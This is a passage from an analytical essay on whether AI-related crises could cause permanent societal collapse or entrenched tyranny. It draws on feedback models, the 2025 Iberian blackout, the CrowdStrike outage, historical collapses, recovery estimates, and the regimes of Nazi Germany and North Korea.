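This example uses r = 0.5 a year and starts with one unit of unrest and no repression. The table shows the two harms added together.

| | No feedback | a = b = 0.3 | a = b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, compared with r² = 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
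| After 5 years | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| After 10 years | 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| After 20 years | practically 0 | 0.02 | 7.4 |

In the middle column, feedback makes the total harm over all the years two and a half times as large, but it doesn't cause a runaway process. Bales's claim that AI harms could do much more damage together than separately could therefore be true even if every crisis eventually passed. In the last column, the links are only twice as strong, but the harms double about every seven years.

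The outcome depends on the product ab, so one strong link isn't enough to keep the harms growing. In a domino effect, where x affects y but y has no effect on x, one of the links is zero and the harms always fade in the end. With a = b = 0.6, a government could stop the growth by halving one of the links, for instance by training police to respond to protests without provoking more of them. It could also stop the growth by speeding up recovery until r is above 0.6.

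The example also suggests that slowing recovery is a warning sign. As ab approaches r², the half-life of a disturbance grows from about 1.4 years without feedback to 3.5 years when a and b are 0.3, and 14 years when they are 0.45. A society that took longer and longer to recover from similar shocks might be nearing the threshold, even if it had recovered every time so far.

### Why growth is not the same as permanence

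The last column of the table doesn't yet show a path to permanent disaster. Its harms would grow forever, which is impossible, since unrest can't exceed the whole population rioting. Something has to stop the growth, and the equations don't include it. They also allow a full recovery at any time. If a reform in year 20 brought a and b back down to 0.3, the harms would fade as they do in the middle column, only from a higher starting point.

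For the damage to outlast its cause, the system needs a second stable state, a bad condition to which it returns after small disturbances. Suppose that a single harm x fades at rate 0.5 but also feeds itself, slightly when it is small and strongly when it is large, up to a ceiling:

dx/dt = 1.25x²/(1 + x²) − 0.5x

The system can now rest at 0 or at 2, with a tipping point at 0.5. If a shock raises x from 0 to 0.4, x falls back to 0, but if it raises x to 0.6, x climbs to 2 and stays there after the shock has gone. A modest improvement that then lowered x to 1 wouldn't last, because x would climb back to 2.

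Even this state can be reversed. A large enough effort could push x below 0.5, after which it would fade by itself. Weakening the self-feeding term by a little more than a fifth would eliminate the bad state. The bad state lasts forever in the equation only because the equation leaves out outside events. In the real world it would have some chance of ending each year, and the model gives no information about how large that chance is. A claim of permanent failure therefore has to show that the bad state exists, that society could cross into it, and that nobody would later be able to push it back.

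Lawrence and colleagues define a crisis as a harmful state of disequilibrium, which is different from settling into a new equilibrium. Their account therefore explains how multiple systems could fail together better than it explains why they would remain in failure.

### What two real cascades did

Two recent failures show what these models capture and what they leave out.

| | Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | CrowdStrike failure, 19 July 2024 |
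|---|---|---|
| Cause | Voltage on the grid rose too high and operators could not bring it down | A faulty update to security software made Windows computers crash |
| Spread | Power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected others | CrowdStrike, the software company, sent the same file to customers worldwide |
| Speed | Under 30 seconds from the first large disconnection to the blackout | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the file |
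| Affected | Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, more than 50 million people | About 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, under 1% of those running Windows |
| Time to restore | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | About 97% of computers within six days; nearly all within ten |
| What limited the damage | Lines to France disconnected automatically; hydroelectric plants restarted without outside power; France and Morocco then supplied electricity | The file stopped going out quickly; computers with other operating systems, or switched off at the time, were unaffected |

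The blackout was as abrupt as a collapse in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, although the loop that caused it ran within the power system. A dead grid is also a good example of a second stable state, because most power stations need electricity to start. Without intervention, the grid would have stayed dark indefinitely. Operators responded within minutes, following plans prepared for this situation. They began with hydroelectric plants that can run without outside power and reconnected the country piece by piece.

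The connection to France could have carried the disturbance further into Europe, so automatic equipment cut it. Later it carried electricity that helped restart northern Spain. In the network model, a connection between the two systems can only pass on failure, but in practice it may also help with repair. The table omits the effects on people. Phones stopped working as the batteries at mobile masts ran down, stopped trains stranded thousands of passengers, and several people died, including a family in Galicia poisoned by fumes from a generator.

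In the CrowdStrike failure, computers failed together mostly because they ran the same software, not because they brought one another down. That is closer to a common stress than to a chain of failures. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that the first failures are random, so their model underestimates this danger. A hospital's backup computer was no help if it ran the same program. Many institutions could likewise fail together if they relied on one AI model and it had a fault.

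Many of these computers also got stuck, crashing each time they restarted and loaded the bad file. Withdrawing the file did little for them, since technicians often had to visit each machine and delete it by hand. Some machines needed recovery keys stored on other computers that had also crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner from the same fault. Differences in preparation affected the length of the disruption at least as much as the original error did.

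In both cases the bad state was stable, but it lasted days at most because many people outside it had the knowledge and equipment to end it. Neither case shows that such people would always be available. Both failures were accidents, whereas the attackers in Kasirzadeh's scenario might strike again during repairs or destroy large transformers that take many months to replace. But the damage would become permanent only if the repairers were out of action long enough for their skills and equipment to disappear.

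### Models of AI and their thresholds

Many recent models of collapse assume the thresholds that matter most. The limitations section of *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), a model of planetary limits, states that the terms for nonlinear effects were chosen to keep the mathematics manageable, not fitted to data, and that the model leaves out trade, adaptation and political conflict. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates several imagined futures 200 times each over 1,000 years. A future called "Big Brother" collapses nearly ten times on average, and one called "Golden Age" never does. These results mainly reflect the assumptions built into each future, so they are not evidence that surveillance states are fragile.

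A model specifically about AI has the same problem. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, considers a world that already has AGI, meaning AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. He argues that governments will chase whatever crisis is most visible, delegate more decisions to AI, and lose the expertise they would need to take those decisions back. He represents an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations by C:

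C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and U is 1 if the institution isn't using its capacity and 0 if it is. An institution that delegates everything therefore loses 17% of its capacity each year. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more. In Sahoo's baseline case, capacity falls below a threshold after 15 to 20 years, and he calls the loss irreversible from then on.

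The two erosion rates come from other subjects, including outsourcing in manufacturing, the privatisation of prisons and the fading of individual skills. They are reasonable first guesses, but nobody has measured them in governments that delegate decisions to AI. The threshold has even less support, because Sahoo offers no data on where it lies. He assumes that once capacity falls below it, rebuilding would be too expensive for any institution to choose.

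Sahoo reports that the threshold exists under all three sets of rates he tried, although the time to reach it varies from 8 to 50 years. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because nothing in the equation can make C rise. A quantity that shrinks by at least some fixed percentage each year will eventually fall below any positive threshold, whatever the percentage. Real institutions can hire experts, train staff and take work back from contractors, but the equation has no term for any of these. He also reports that capacity recovers under his full package of reforms, which can't happen in the equation as he gives it.

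His check against history uses the US federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and never returned to its earlier level. He also describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because $150 billion was only about a twentieth of the total in 2007. The percentages are probably shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the decline is real, AI didn't cause it, and Congress could have reversed it during those 17 years.

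Researchers could measure some of this directly by switching off the AI for a week in offices that have relied on it for different lengths of time, then recording how well staff decide cases and how long they take to return to their earlier standard. If recovery took a little longer with each year of reliance, Sahoo's erosion would be real but reversible. If recovery became much slower beyond some point, or staff didn't recover even with retraining and extra money, that would be the first evidence of a threshold.

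## Societies that collapsed, and how they recovered

Most models of collapse don't cover recovery, but the historical record does. People have rebuilt after many collapses, sometimes within a few generations and sometimes over many centuries. What they had to rebuild varied greatly, because "collapse" can mean several losses that need not happen together. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on predicting societal collapse, lists signs such as the decline of law, monumental building, education and trade, and the break-up of a territory once under one government. Whether a collapse could be permanent depends mostly on the breakdown of the state, the loss of population and the loss of knowledge.

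### Rome, the Bronze Age and the Black Death

In the western Roman Empire, the state failed first. Florian Jehn's *The people's history of collapse* (2025), a review of Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, explains that conquest had paid for Rome's army and kept taxes low. When the empire ran out of rich neighbours it could defeat, the elite kept enriching itself while most people grew poorer, and the weakened state could not hold off its enemies. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476. Jehn reports that empires tended to collapse politically within years or decades and economically within about a century, while population and the ways people stored and shared information changed over several centuries.

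The city of Rome, probably the first to reach a million inhabitants, shrank to some tens of thousands and did not pass its old peak until the 1930s. Rome's slow regrowth exaggerates how long Europe took to recover, because the city had been so large only while an empire fed it. London reached a million more than a century before Rome returned to that size.

Western Europeans lost skills that needed a rich state or a large market, such as building huge concrete structures, and most of their scholars could no longer read Greek. But much of the knowledge survived elsewhere. The eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted until 1453, and scholars in the Islamic world translated and extended Greek science and medicine. From the twelfth century, translators in Spain and Sicily put much of this work into Latin.

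The collapse of the Late Bronze Age, between about 1200 and 1150 BC, hit a group of connected states. Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, fell, while Egypt and Assyria survived with much less power. Raiders from the sea, a shift in climate and food shortages all contributed. The states also relied on one another for food and tin, which they needed to make bronze, and Jehn writes that most of them could not cope once those connections failed. They are the nearest ancient parallel to the interdependent networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled.

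Greece also lost writing. Mycenaean scribes used a script called Linear B, mainly for palace accounts, and few other people seem to have known it. The script disappeared with the palaces. Greeks did not write again for about four centuries, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of modern Lebanon whose cities had survived the collapse. Farming, pottery and metalworking never stopped, probably because so many people knew how to do them.

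Jehn adds that most people seem to have become taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses, since they no longer had to support a ruling class. But skeletons from after a collapse only show how the survivors lived, and when many people die, the rest have more land each. In the Roman collapse, regions that had specialised in one product for a large market suffered badly when that market vanished.

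Unlike Rome, Europe's major states survived the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans between 1347 and 1351. England and France kept fighting the Hundred Years' War. The survivors had the same fields, tools, buildings and books to share among fewer people, and Europe regained its earlier population in about two centuries.

How survivors of the Black Death fared depended partly on politics. In *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, Jehn (2024) reports that in England wealth spread more widely and workers gained rights, while in Egypt the rulers mostly became more repressive and shared nothing. English landowners were not much more generous than Egypt's rulers. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but employers who were short of workers kept breaking it.

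| | Western Roman Empire | Late Bronze Age | Europe after the Black Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Broke up into smaller kingdoms | Greek palaces and Hittite Empire disappeared; Egypt and Assyria shrank | Major states survived |
| Population | Fell slowly and unevenly | Fell sharply in Greece, by an uncertain amount | Fell by a quarter to a half in about four years |
| Knowledge | Large-scale building and much Greek learning lost in the west | Writing lost in Greece | Little lost |
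| Recovery | Many centuries | About four centuries for writing in Greece | About two centuries for population |
| What helped | The eastern empire, the Church and the Islamic world | Phoenician cities and other surviving states | Working governments and undamaged property |

A government can therefore survive the loss of up to half its population. Even when a government collapses, most of the society's knowledge can survive. In both cases where knowledge was lost, outsiders later supplied much of it.

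### Do disasters strengthen societies or wear them out?

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis implies that repeated shocks leave a society weaker. But in a 2024 study in *Nature*, the archaeologist Philip Riris and colleagues found that frequent disturbances made past populations more resilient. They analysed more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates spanning 30,000 years (Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations*, 2024) from 16 locations (*Historical data suggest hard knocks to human societies build long-term resilience*, 2024).

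Radiocarbon dating gives the age of organic remains. Larger populations leave more remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough guide to how many people were alive. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) explains that researchers fitted a long-term trend to each population, then measured how far and for how long it fell below the trend.

The median disturbance lasted 98 years, and many lasted centuries. (Jehn says most declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from and the longest took 2,000, so he may be measuring a slightly different period.) Populations that had suffered more frequent downturns withstood new ones better and recovered from them faster. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups but were also more resilient overall.

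Riris suggests that people learned from each disaster. He also offers the less comforting explanation that groups that already had useful tools and customs survived while others did not. The data also call for caution. A region with long downturns can fit fewer of them into the same period, so frequent downturns would go together with quick recoveries for that reason alone, unless the statistics correct for it. And radiocarbon dates show that people were living in a place again, but they could be newcomers who moved in after the earlier inhabitants died or left.

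Even if the finding holds, it is only partly reassuring about AI. The downturns were often generations apart, so people had time to recover and adapt, but the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario overlap. Jehn points out that modern civilization has little experience recovering from such collapses, so on this evidence it might recover slowly.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 premodern states from a five-thousand-year period. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons. Timothy Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*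 (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on the internal condition of the society they hit. This is the best historical support for Kasirzadeh's idea that a shock may be fatal only because of what came before it.

The levelling-off is harder to interpret. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones end early and the sturdy ones make up a growing share of those that remain. The average risk can then level off while each state's own risk keeps rising. This sorting can't explain the early rise in risk, because it only lowers the average. Gaps in the record might explain part of that rise, since states that lasted just a few years are the least likely to have left a trace, and leaving them out makes young states look safer than they were.

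A state can also end without a wider collapse. When the Qing dynasty replaced the Ming in 1644, many people died in the fighting, but China kept its writing, its examinations for officials and much of its system of government.

The third study, *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025), covers crises whether or not they destroyed a state. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues built a database of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age, partly to avoid relying on a few famous cases such as Rome. They found that the consequences varied widely, were largely unpredictable and did not correlate with one another, and concluded that there is no typical crisis.

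In an earlier version of the paper, which Jehn summarises, the median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than 200. About half involved a civil war. Only about 5%, or roughly eight cases, led to some kind of collapse, which is too few to show what set them apart. Severe crises were as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BC, so the growth of institutions had not made crises milder.

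The lack of correlation is some evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario. If one disaster regularly set off the others, crises with one bad consequence should have been more likely to have the others too. Her reply that the modern world is far more interconnected is somewhat persuasive, since few of the societies in the database depended on a shared power grid or financial system.

### Why survivors would probably rebuild

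A collapse could become permanent because humanity goes extinct or because the survivors never rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez examined the first possibility in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, a report funded by the Forethought Foundation. She judged extinction within about a generation to be "exceedingly unlikely" if a catastrophe killed 50% of the world's population, "very unlikely" if it killed 90%, and "fairly unlikely" if it killed 99.99%. The last two cases also included severe damage to infrastructure and the climate. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

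In her account, the survivors would first live on stored food and other supplies. She calls this the grace period and expects it to last one to ten years after the mildest catastrophe. Those who didn't know how to farm or fish would have to learn before the supplies ran out. The survivors would probably be scattered in many groups, so a drought or epidemic that destroyed one would miss most of the others.

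She illustrates this with eight million survivors, assuming pessimistically that each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all of them die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez acknowledges that this calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. If there were a 10% chance that one cause, such as extreme climate change, would kill them all, the risk of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were. She also leaves aside whether the survivors might stagnate forever or end up in a permanent dystopia.

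The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about rebuilding too. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that even a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have libraries, machines to copy, and some engineers and chemists. In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield also considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

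The time needed to rebuild depends heavily on the starting point. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years under favorable conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop a complex preindustrial state, and 500 to industrialize. If Rodriguez is right that many farmers would survive, people could skip most of the first stage and perhaps much of the second.

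Even a very slow recovery is not a permanent failure. Let q be the chance that the survivors rebuild an industrial society in a given century, and e the chance that they die out in that century. If both are small and constant, the probability that they rebuild before dying out is

q / (q + e).

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, per century. Suppose the survivors of a collapse face that risk, and let q be their chance of rebuilding in any given century. If q is 1%, they wait 10,000 years on average but have a 99% chance of eventually rebuilding. If q is 0.1%, the chance is still 91%, and it falls to 50% only when q is also 0.01%. A small, scattered population would be in more danger than Ord's figure suggests, but even if the extinction risk were ten times higher, a q of 1% would give a 91% chance of recovery. Anyone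 arguing that a collapse would probably be permanent has to explain why q would be close to zero.

### Fuel, weapons and specialists

The most common explanation for why an industrial civilization might not recover is a lack of fuel. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach easily, and people have since burned much of it. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that a new civilization therefore could not industrialise the same way. MacAskill shares this worry, which is one reason he wants to leave the remaining accessible coal in the ground.

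But survivors might be able to rebuild industry another way. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and rivers can drive machinery and generators. Jehn notes that metals could be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because survivors could melt down metal that earlier people had already refined. Making charcoal takes a great deal of forest, so the new industry might stay small for a long time. That is a good reason to expect q to be lower, but not to expect it to be zero.

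Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so it is hard to tell whether it was likely to happen eventually or was a fluke. Jehn thinks a collapsed society would be fairly likely to recover to a preindustrial level, but is unsure whether it would industrialise again.

Kemp, who studies societal collapse and was one of Scheffer's co-authors, has broader reasons for doubt. As Jehn summarises Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, past collapses often freed people from extractive rulers, but a modern one would be much worse. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would make any fighting deadlier, and climate change has made the planet less hospitable. People also could not easily return to a simpler economy, because modern production depends on distant suppliers. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, factories on several continents closed as stocks of hard drives and similar parts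 ran out.

These are mostly reasons to expect more deaths, and they matter less for whether the survivors could ever rebuild. Weapons are a partial exception, since a recovered civilization could make them again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. By that definition, a recovered society would soon face the same danger again, perhaps with less fuel left for another recovery.

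Dependence on specialists affects rebuilding more directly. The loss of Linear B shows how a skill can disappear when only a few people practise it, and today only a few companies can make the most advanced computer chips. Unlike the Mycenaeans, modern societies have printed instructions for many things in thousands of libraries, but instructions are not always enough. Rodriguez describes how the more than 100 well-equipped members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills that had kept the Inuit alive there for generations.

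Many people do have such skills. Rodriguez estimates that there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, and expects that at least a tenth of those who survived a catastrophe could keep feeding themselves, very likely more than 50 million people. Many of these farmers live in poor regions that depend relatively little on the AI systems, power grids and financial markets that fail in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

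### Every known collapse left neighbours

The historical evidence doesn't show what people would do after a collapse if there were nobody outside to help, which is where evidence would matter most. Every collapse in these studies was regional, and even the Black Death killed only about a tenth of the world's population, so there were always outsiders who could help, as there still are today. Jehn writes that arguably no state has collapsed in a lasting way since the colonial era, because other states and investors step in, and failed states usually get a new government within a few years.

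The historical record also could not include a permanent global collapse, because only a civilization that recovered would have historians to study it. Suppose a thousand worlds each suffer three global collapses, and each collapse has a 50% chance of being permanent. Only about 125 of those worlds would recover all three times. Their historians would see only recoveries, just as they would if recovery were certain.

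This problem applies only to global collapses, because regional ones leave people elsewhere who can record them. Some regional collapses were permanent for the people involved. The Norse settlements in Greenland, for example, died out in the fifteenth century, while the Inuit continued to live there. Rodriguez argues more generally that many societies never recovered, but humanity did because its groups were spread out and different from one another.

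The case against unrecoverable collapse therefore depends less on past recoveries than on how much would remain and how long survivors would have to use it. On both counts, Kasirzadeh's scenario falls well short of permanent failure. Blackouts, crashes and regional wars could kill a very large number of people and still leave billions of survivors with most of the world's farmland, books and tools. For the collapse to be permanent, it would have to kill far more people than any past disaster, or something would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding for thousands of years. A ruined climate or a hostile power might do that, although the outcome under a hostile power would be closer to a dystopia than a collapse.

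### Recovering from tyranny is a different problem

After a collapse, most survivors want food, safety and trade to return, and few have a lasting interest in stopping them. The rulers of a dystopia have an interest in preventing change and an organisation that can do it. The police may learn from a failed revolt how to stop the next one, whereas a failed attempt to rebuild a mill doesn't necessarily make the next attempt harder.

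A form of rule can outlive many individual states. Scheffer and colleagues measured the lifespans of states and found that the annual probability of a state ending rose for two centuries and then stayed roughly level. A regime can have a real chance of lasting forever only if that probability keeps falling, so their findings suggest that individual states eventually end, but they don't rule out a form of rule that persists from one state to the next. Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University, while emperors ruled China, with interruptions, from 221 BC to 1912. People living under a bad order gain little from the fall of a dynasty if the next one governs in the same way.

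Many of the ways people escaped oppressive rule in the past also depended on having somewhere else to go or someone else to intervene. In Jehn's summary of Kemp, people in early settlements often escaped domination by rebelling or leaving. As states and empires grew more powerful, such rebellions became rarer, and states more often fell to drought, invasion or corruption. Egypt's rulers kept power for more than 160 years after the Black Death, until the Ottomans conquered the country in 1517. A world government would have no foreign power to conquer it, and if it could also withstand droughts and epidemics, that resilience would be bad for everyone who wanted it to end.

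Revolutions may also have contributed to reform. Jehn reports that in the earlier version of the study by Hoyer and colleagues, reforms followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that did not. The severity of the crisis made no difference. Revolutions may happen more often where reform is already likely, so preventing them wouldn't necessarily cut the rate from 65% to 23%. But if revolutions help cause reform, a government that used AI to prevent them could go through one severe crisis after another without reforming.

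## Germany and North Korea: economic crisis, surveillance and violence combined

North Korea's rulers survived a severe crisis without reforming and without AI. A famine in the 1990s killed around a million people, but the same family still governs the country. The Nazi regime in Germany came to power in an economic crisis and also combined surveillance with violence, but it lasted only twelve years. Comparing the two gives some idea of whether economic hardship, surveillance and violence reinforce one another, and which exit routes they close.

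### From the Depression to dictatorship

Germany became a full democracy only after losing the First World War. Its new system worked fairly well for much of the 1920s, but unemployment then rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) describes how Chancellor Heinrich Brüning responded from 1930 by cutting spending and raising taxes. He did this through emergency decrees, without normal debate in parliament. He believed visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and help end the payments Germany owed for the war.

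| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Under 3% | Before the Depression |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | Two months after the first austerity decree |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | Two years of austerity; Brüning had just lost office |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | A new chancellor had begun to ease austerity |
| March 1933 | 44% | Hitler was already chancellor; violence and intimidation marred the vote |

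The Nazis never won a majority, and they were losing votes shortly before they took power. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler in January 1933 to lead a right-wing coalition in which only two other ministers were Nazis. The conservatives around Hindenburg expected to control Hitler.

*The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) outlines how Hitler went from a minority position in a coalition to absolute power in eighteen months. He used a fire at the parliament building in February 1933 to curb parliament's powers. The decree issued the next day also suspended civil liberties, including the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and police and Nazi paramilitaries arrested thousands of Communists. In March the remaining deputies let the government make laws without them. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler also took over the presidency.

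### How much did the slump matter?

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared election results and austerity across about a hundred cities and a thousand districts. Where austerity was one standard deviation (a measure of how far places typically differ from the average) more severe, the Nazi vote was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. Economic conditions might have caused both the cuts and the votes, so they also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where conditions were similar but budgets differed, and found much the same result.

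"Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party" found that death rates rose more in cities that cut health spending more, and that the Nazis gained more votes there. Unemployed people more often turned to the Communists. Austerity helped the Nazis most in rural areas and in places with many civil servants and self-employed people, who still had something to lose. If AI displaces many workers, the political reaction may therefore come as much from people who fear losing their position as from those already out of work.

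The evidence on taxes is weaker than the evidence on spending. Higher taxes on wages were associated with more Nazi votes only when the researchers included the March 1933 election, which was hardly free. Comparisons between places also can't show how much of the Nazis' national rise austerity caused, because they leave out whatever affected the whole country.

*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines the far right's national rise more directly, using 171 elections in 28 countries. A single bad year made little reliable difference to the far-right vote, but poor growth over three years increased it. In the basic model, Germany's slump accounts for 4.7 of the roughly 40 percentage points the far right gained there. A model that allows for Germany's lack of democratic experience before 1914 raises this to 7.8 points. Depending on the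 model and on which parties count as far right, the slump explains between an eighth and two-fifths of the rise, which leaves most of it to other causes.

Financial crises seem to have a larger political effect than other slumps. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, collected 827 elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. Far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% within five years of a financial crisis, which would take a party from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and deep slumps without a banking crisis had much less. (The finding about the far right covers only elections since 1919, because the researchers couldn't classify earlier parties reliably.)

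Government majorities also shrank after financial crises, and street protests increased sharply. These findings partly support Bales's argument that one harm can use up a society's capacity to deal with others. But they also suggest that job losses from AI might have milder political effects if banks stayed sound.

### Why some democracies survived the same slump

Cornell and colleagues count 44 periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, 27 of which ended in breakdown. Survival depended heavily on earlier experience of democracy. In Europe and Britain's former settler colonies, all twelve countries with at least ten years of democracy before the First World War remained democratic until 1939. Of the other fifteen, only Finland and Sweden did, though Czechoslovakia remained democratic until 1938.

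Votes followed the same pattern. De Bromhead and colleagues found that the far right's share of the vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929 in countries that had been democracies before 1914. It rose by more than eight points in countries that had lost the First World War, even leaving out Germany, and by about 2.5 points in countries that had not.

Denmark shows how a government could weaken the link between hardship and extremism. The Depression hit Danish farms and industry hard, but on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of Denmark's four main parties agreed on a joint response to the crisis. In 1939 the Danish Nazis won 1.9% of the vote. The agreement was the kind of balancing feedback that Jedlička finds missing from Kasirzadeh's scenario, although it came from party leaders rather than protest.

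It is hard to say how much of this resilience came from democratic experience, because the older democracies were also richer, had stronger civic organisations and had mostly been neutral in the war or on the winning side.

Researchers also disagree about how much the economy contributed to the breakdowns. In *Economic Crisis and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Years*, Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning (2015) found that each one-point fall in three-year average growth raised the risk of breakdown by 11.6%. A five-point fall would raise a yearly risk from 5% to nearly 9%. Two years later, Cornell, Møller and Skaaning concluded that economic crisis in itself was not an important cause.

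The earlier estimate is based on only 18 breakdowns, and its margin of error runs from 3% to 21%. Nine of the 23 breakdowns that Møller and colleagues list happened before the Depression began. But in both studies, crises were dangerous mainly to new and fragile democracies, which seems the safest conclusion. An economic shock from AI would therefore be more dangerous in a country where trust in democratic institutions was already low.

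### Twelve years and an outside defeat

Economic hardship helped the Nazis take power, but they didn't need it to stay in power. Registered unemployment fell from about six million in early 1933 to under one million in 1937, through public works, rearmament and changes in who counted as unemployed. Surveillance and violence increased over the same years. The Gestapo, the secret police, had few officers for a country of more than 60 million people, and relied heavily on ordinary Germans to denounce their neighbours and colleagues. Police used these denunciations to identify people to send to concentration camps, and the threat of the camps made people more afraid of being denounced.

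Germans tried to remove Hitler several times. In July 1944 a group of army officers planted a bomb at his headquarters, but he survived and the regime executed many of the plotters. The Nazis had taken over the old army, so it still contained senior officers with other loyalties. But too few of them joined the plot, even with the war going badly.

The Nazi regime ended when Soviet, American, British and other Allied armies occupied Germany. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, when Soviet troops were already in central Berlin. Admiral Karl Dönitz succeeded him, and his government lasted about three weeks before the Allies arrested its members. Hitler's death is therefore weak evidence about whether the regime could have survived a change of leader in peacetime.

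Without the war, the Nazi regime might have lasted much longer. The dictatorships of Franco in Spain and Salazar in Portugal stayed out of the war and survived into the 1970s, although neither was as extreme. Caplan's question about whether totalitarian regimes fall by accident is hard to answer here because conquest was central to Hitler's plans. In 1941 he attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States while still fighting Britain. A more cautious ruler with the same police would have given the Allies less reason to invade.

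### Surveillance by neighbours, and privileges for the loyal

North Korea's regime nearly ended the same way. In the autumn of 1950, a few months after North Korea invaded the South, American-led forces took its capital, Pyongyang, and advanced towards the Chinese border. China sent in its army and saved the regime. Kim Il-sung, whom the Soviet Union had helped put in power, ruled until 1994. His son Kim Jong-il ruled until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong-un has ruled since.

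North Korea built its surveillance system around people rather than machines. Every household belongs to a neighbourhood unit, the *inminban*, of roughly twenty to forty families. Its leader, usually a woman, keeps track of who lives there, reports unusual spending or behaviour, and helps the police check for unregistered guests at night. At about thirty families per unit, the country's roughly six million households would require around 200,000 leaders. The state also uses informers in workplaces and the army.

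Under a second system, *songbun*, the state divides people broadly into loyal, wavering and hostile groups, largely according to what their parents and grandparents did under Japanese rule and in the Korean War. The classification affects who may live in Pyongyang, attend a good university or hold a sensitive job. The state has also sent whole families to prison camps for one member's offence. Anyone who thinks of resisting therefore has to consider the risk to their parents and children as well as to themselves.

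*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) argues that these controls make it hard for an opposition to form. The regime abolished private business owners as a class and eliminated the clergy, two groups that have often helped lead revolutions elsewhere. The ruling party creates, runs and monitors every organisation, including those for students. Many people may dislike the government, but they have no safe way to find out who agrees with them.

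North Korea's elite receives better housing, food and jobs, mostly in Pyongyang, and would probably lose them if the regime fell. But fear and surveillance affect the elite even more than ordinary citizens, according to an Asian Review of Books review of Jieun Baek's *Privileged But Powerless*, which draws on the accounts of elite escapees. The ruler has reason to watch the elite more closely, since a general can do him more harm than a farmer can.

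### A famine that did not end the regime

North Korea's economy depended on Soviet aid and shrank rapidly when the aid stopped in the early 1990s. Floods in 1995 made food shortages worse, and the state could no longer supply the rations that most city dwellers relied on. Byman and Lind estimate that more than a million people died. In 1997, the commander of US forces in Korea said the country would "disintegrate", and a team of government and outside experts predicted that the regime would collapse within five years.

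Those forecasts assumed that hunger would lead to revolt or make the elite abandon the regime. But starving people spent their energy finding food, and the state gave priority to the army and to Pyongyang. The United States, South Korea, China and others also sent food, which saved many lives but probably also helped the regime, since officials controlled much of the distribution.

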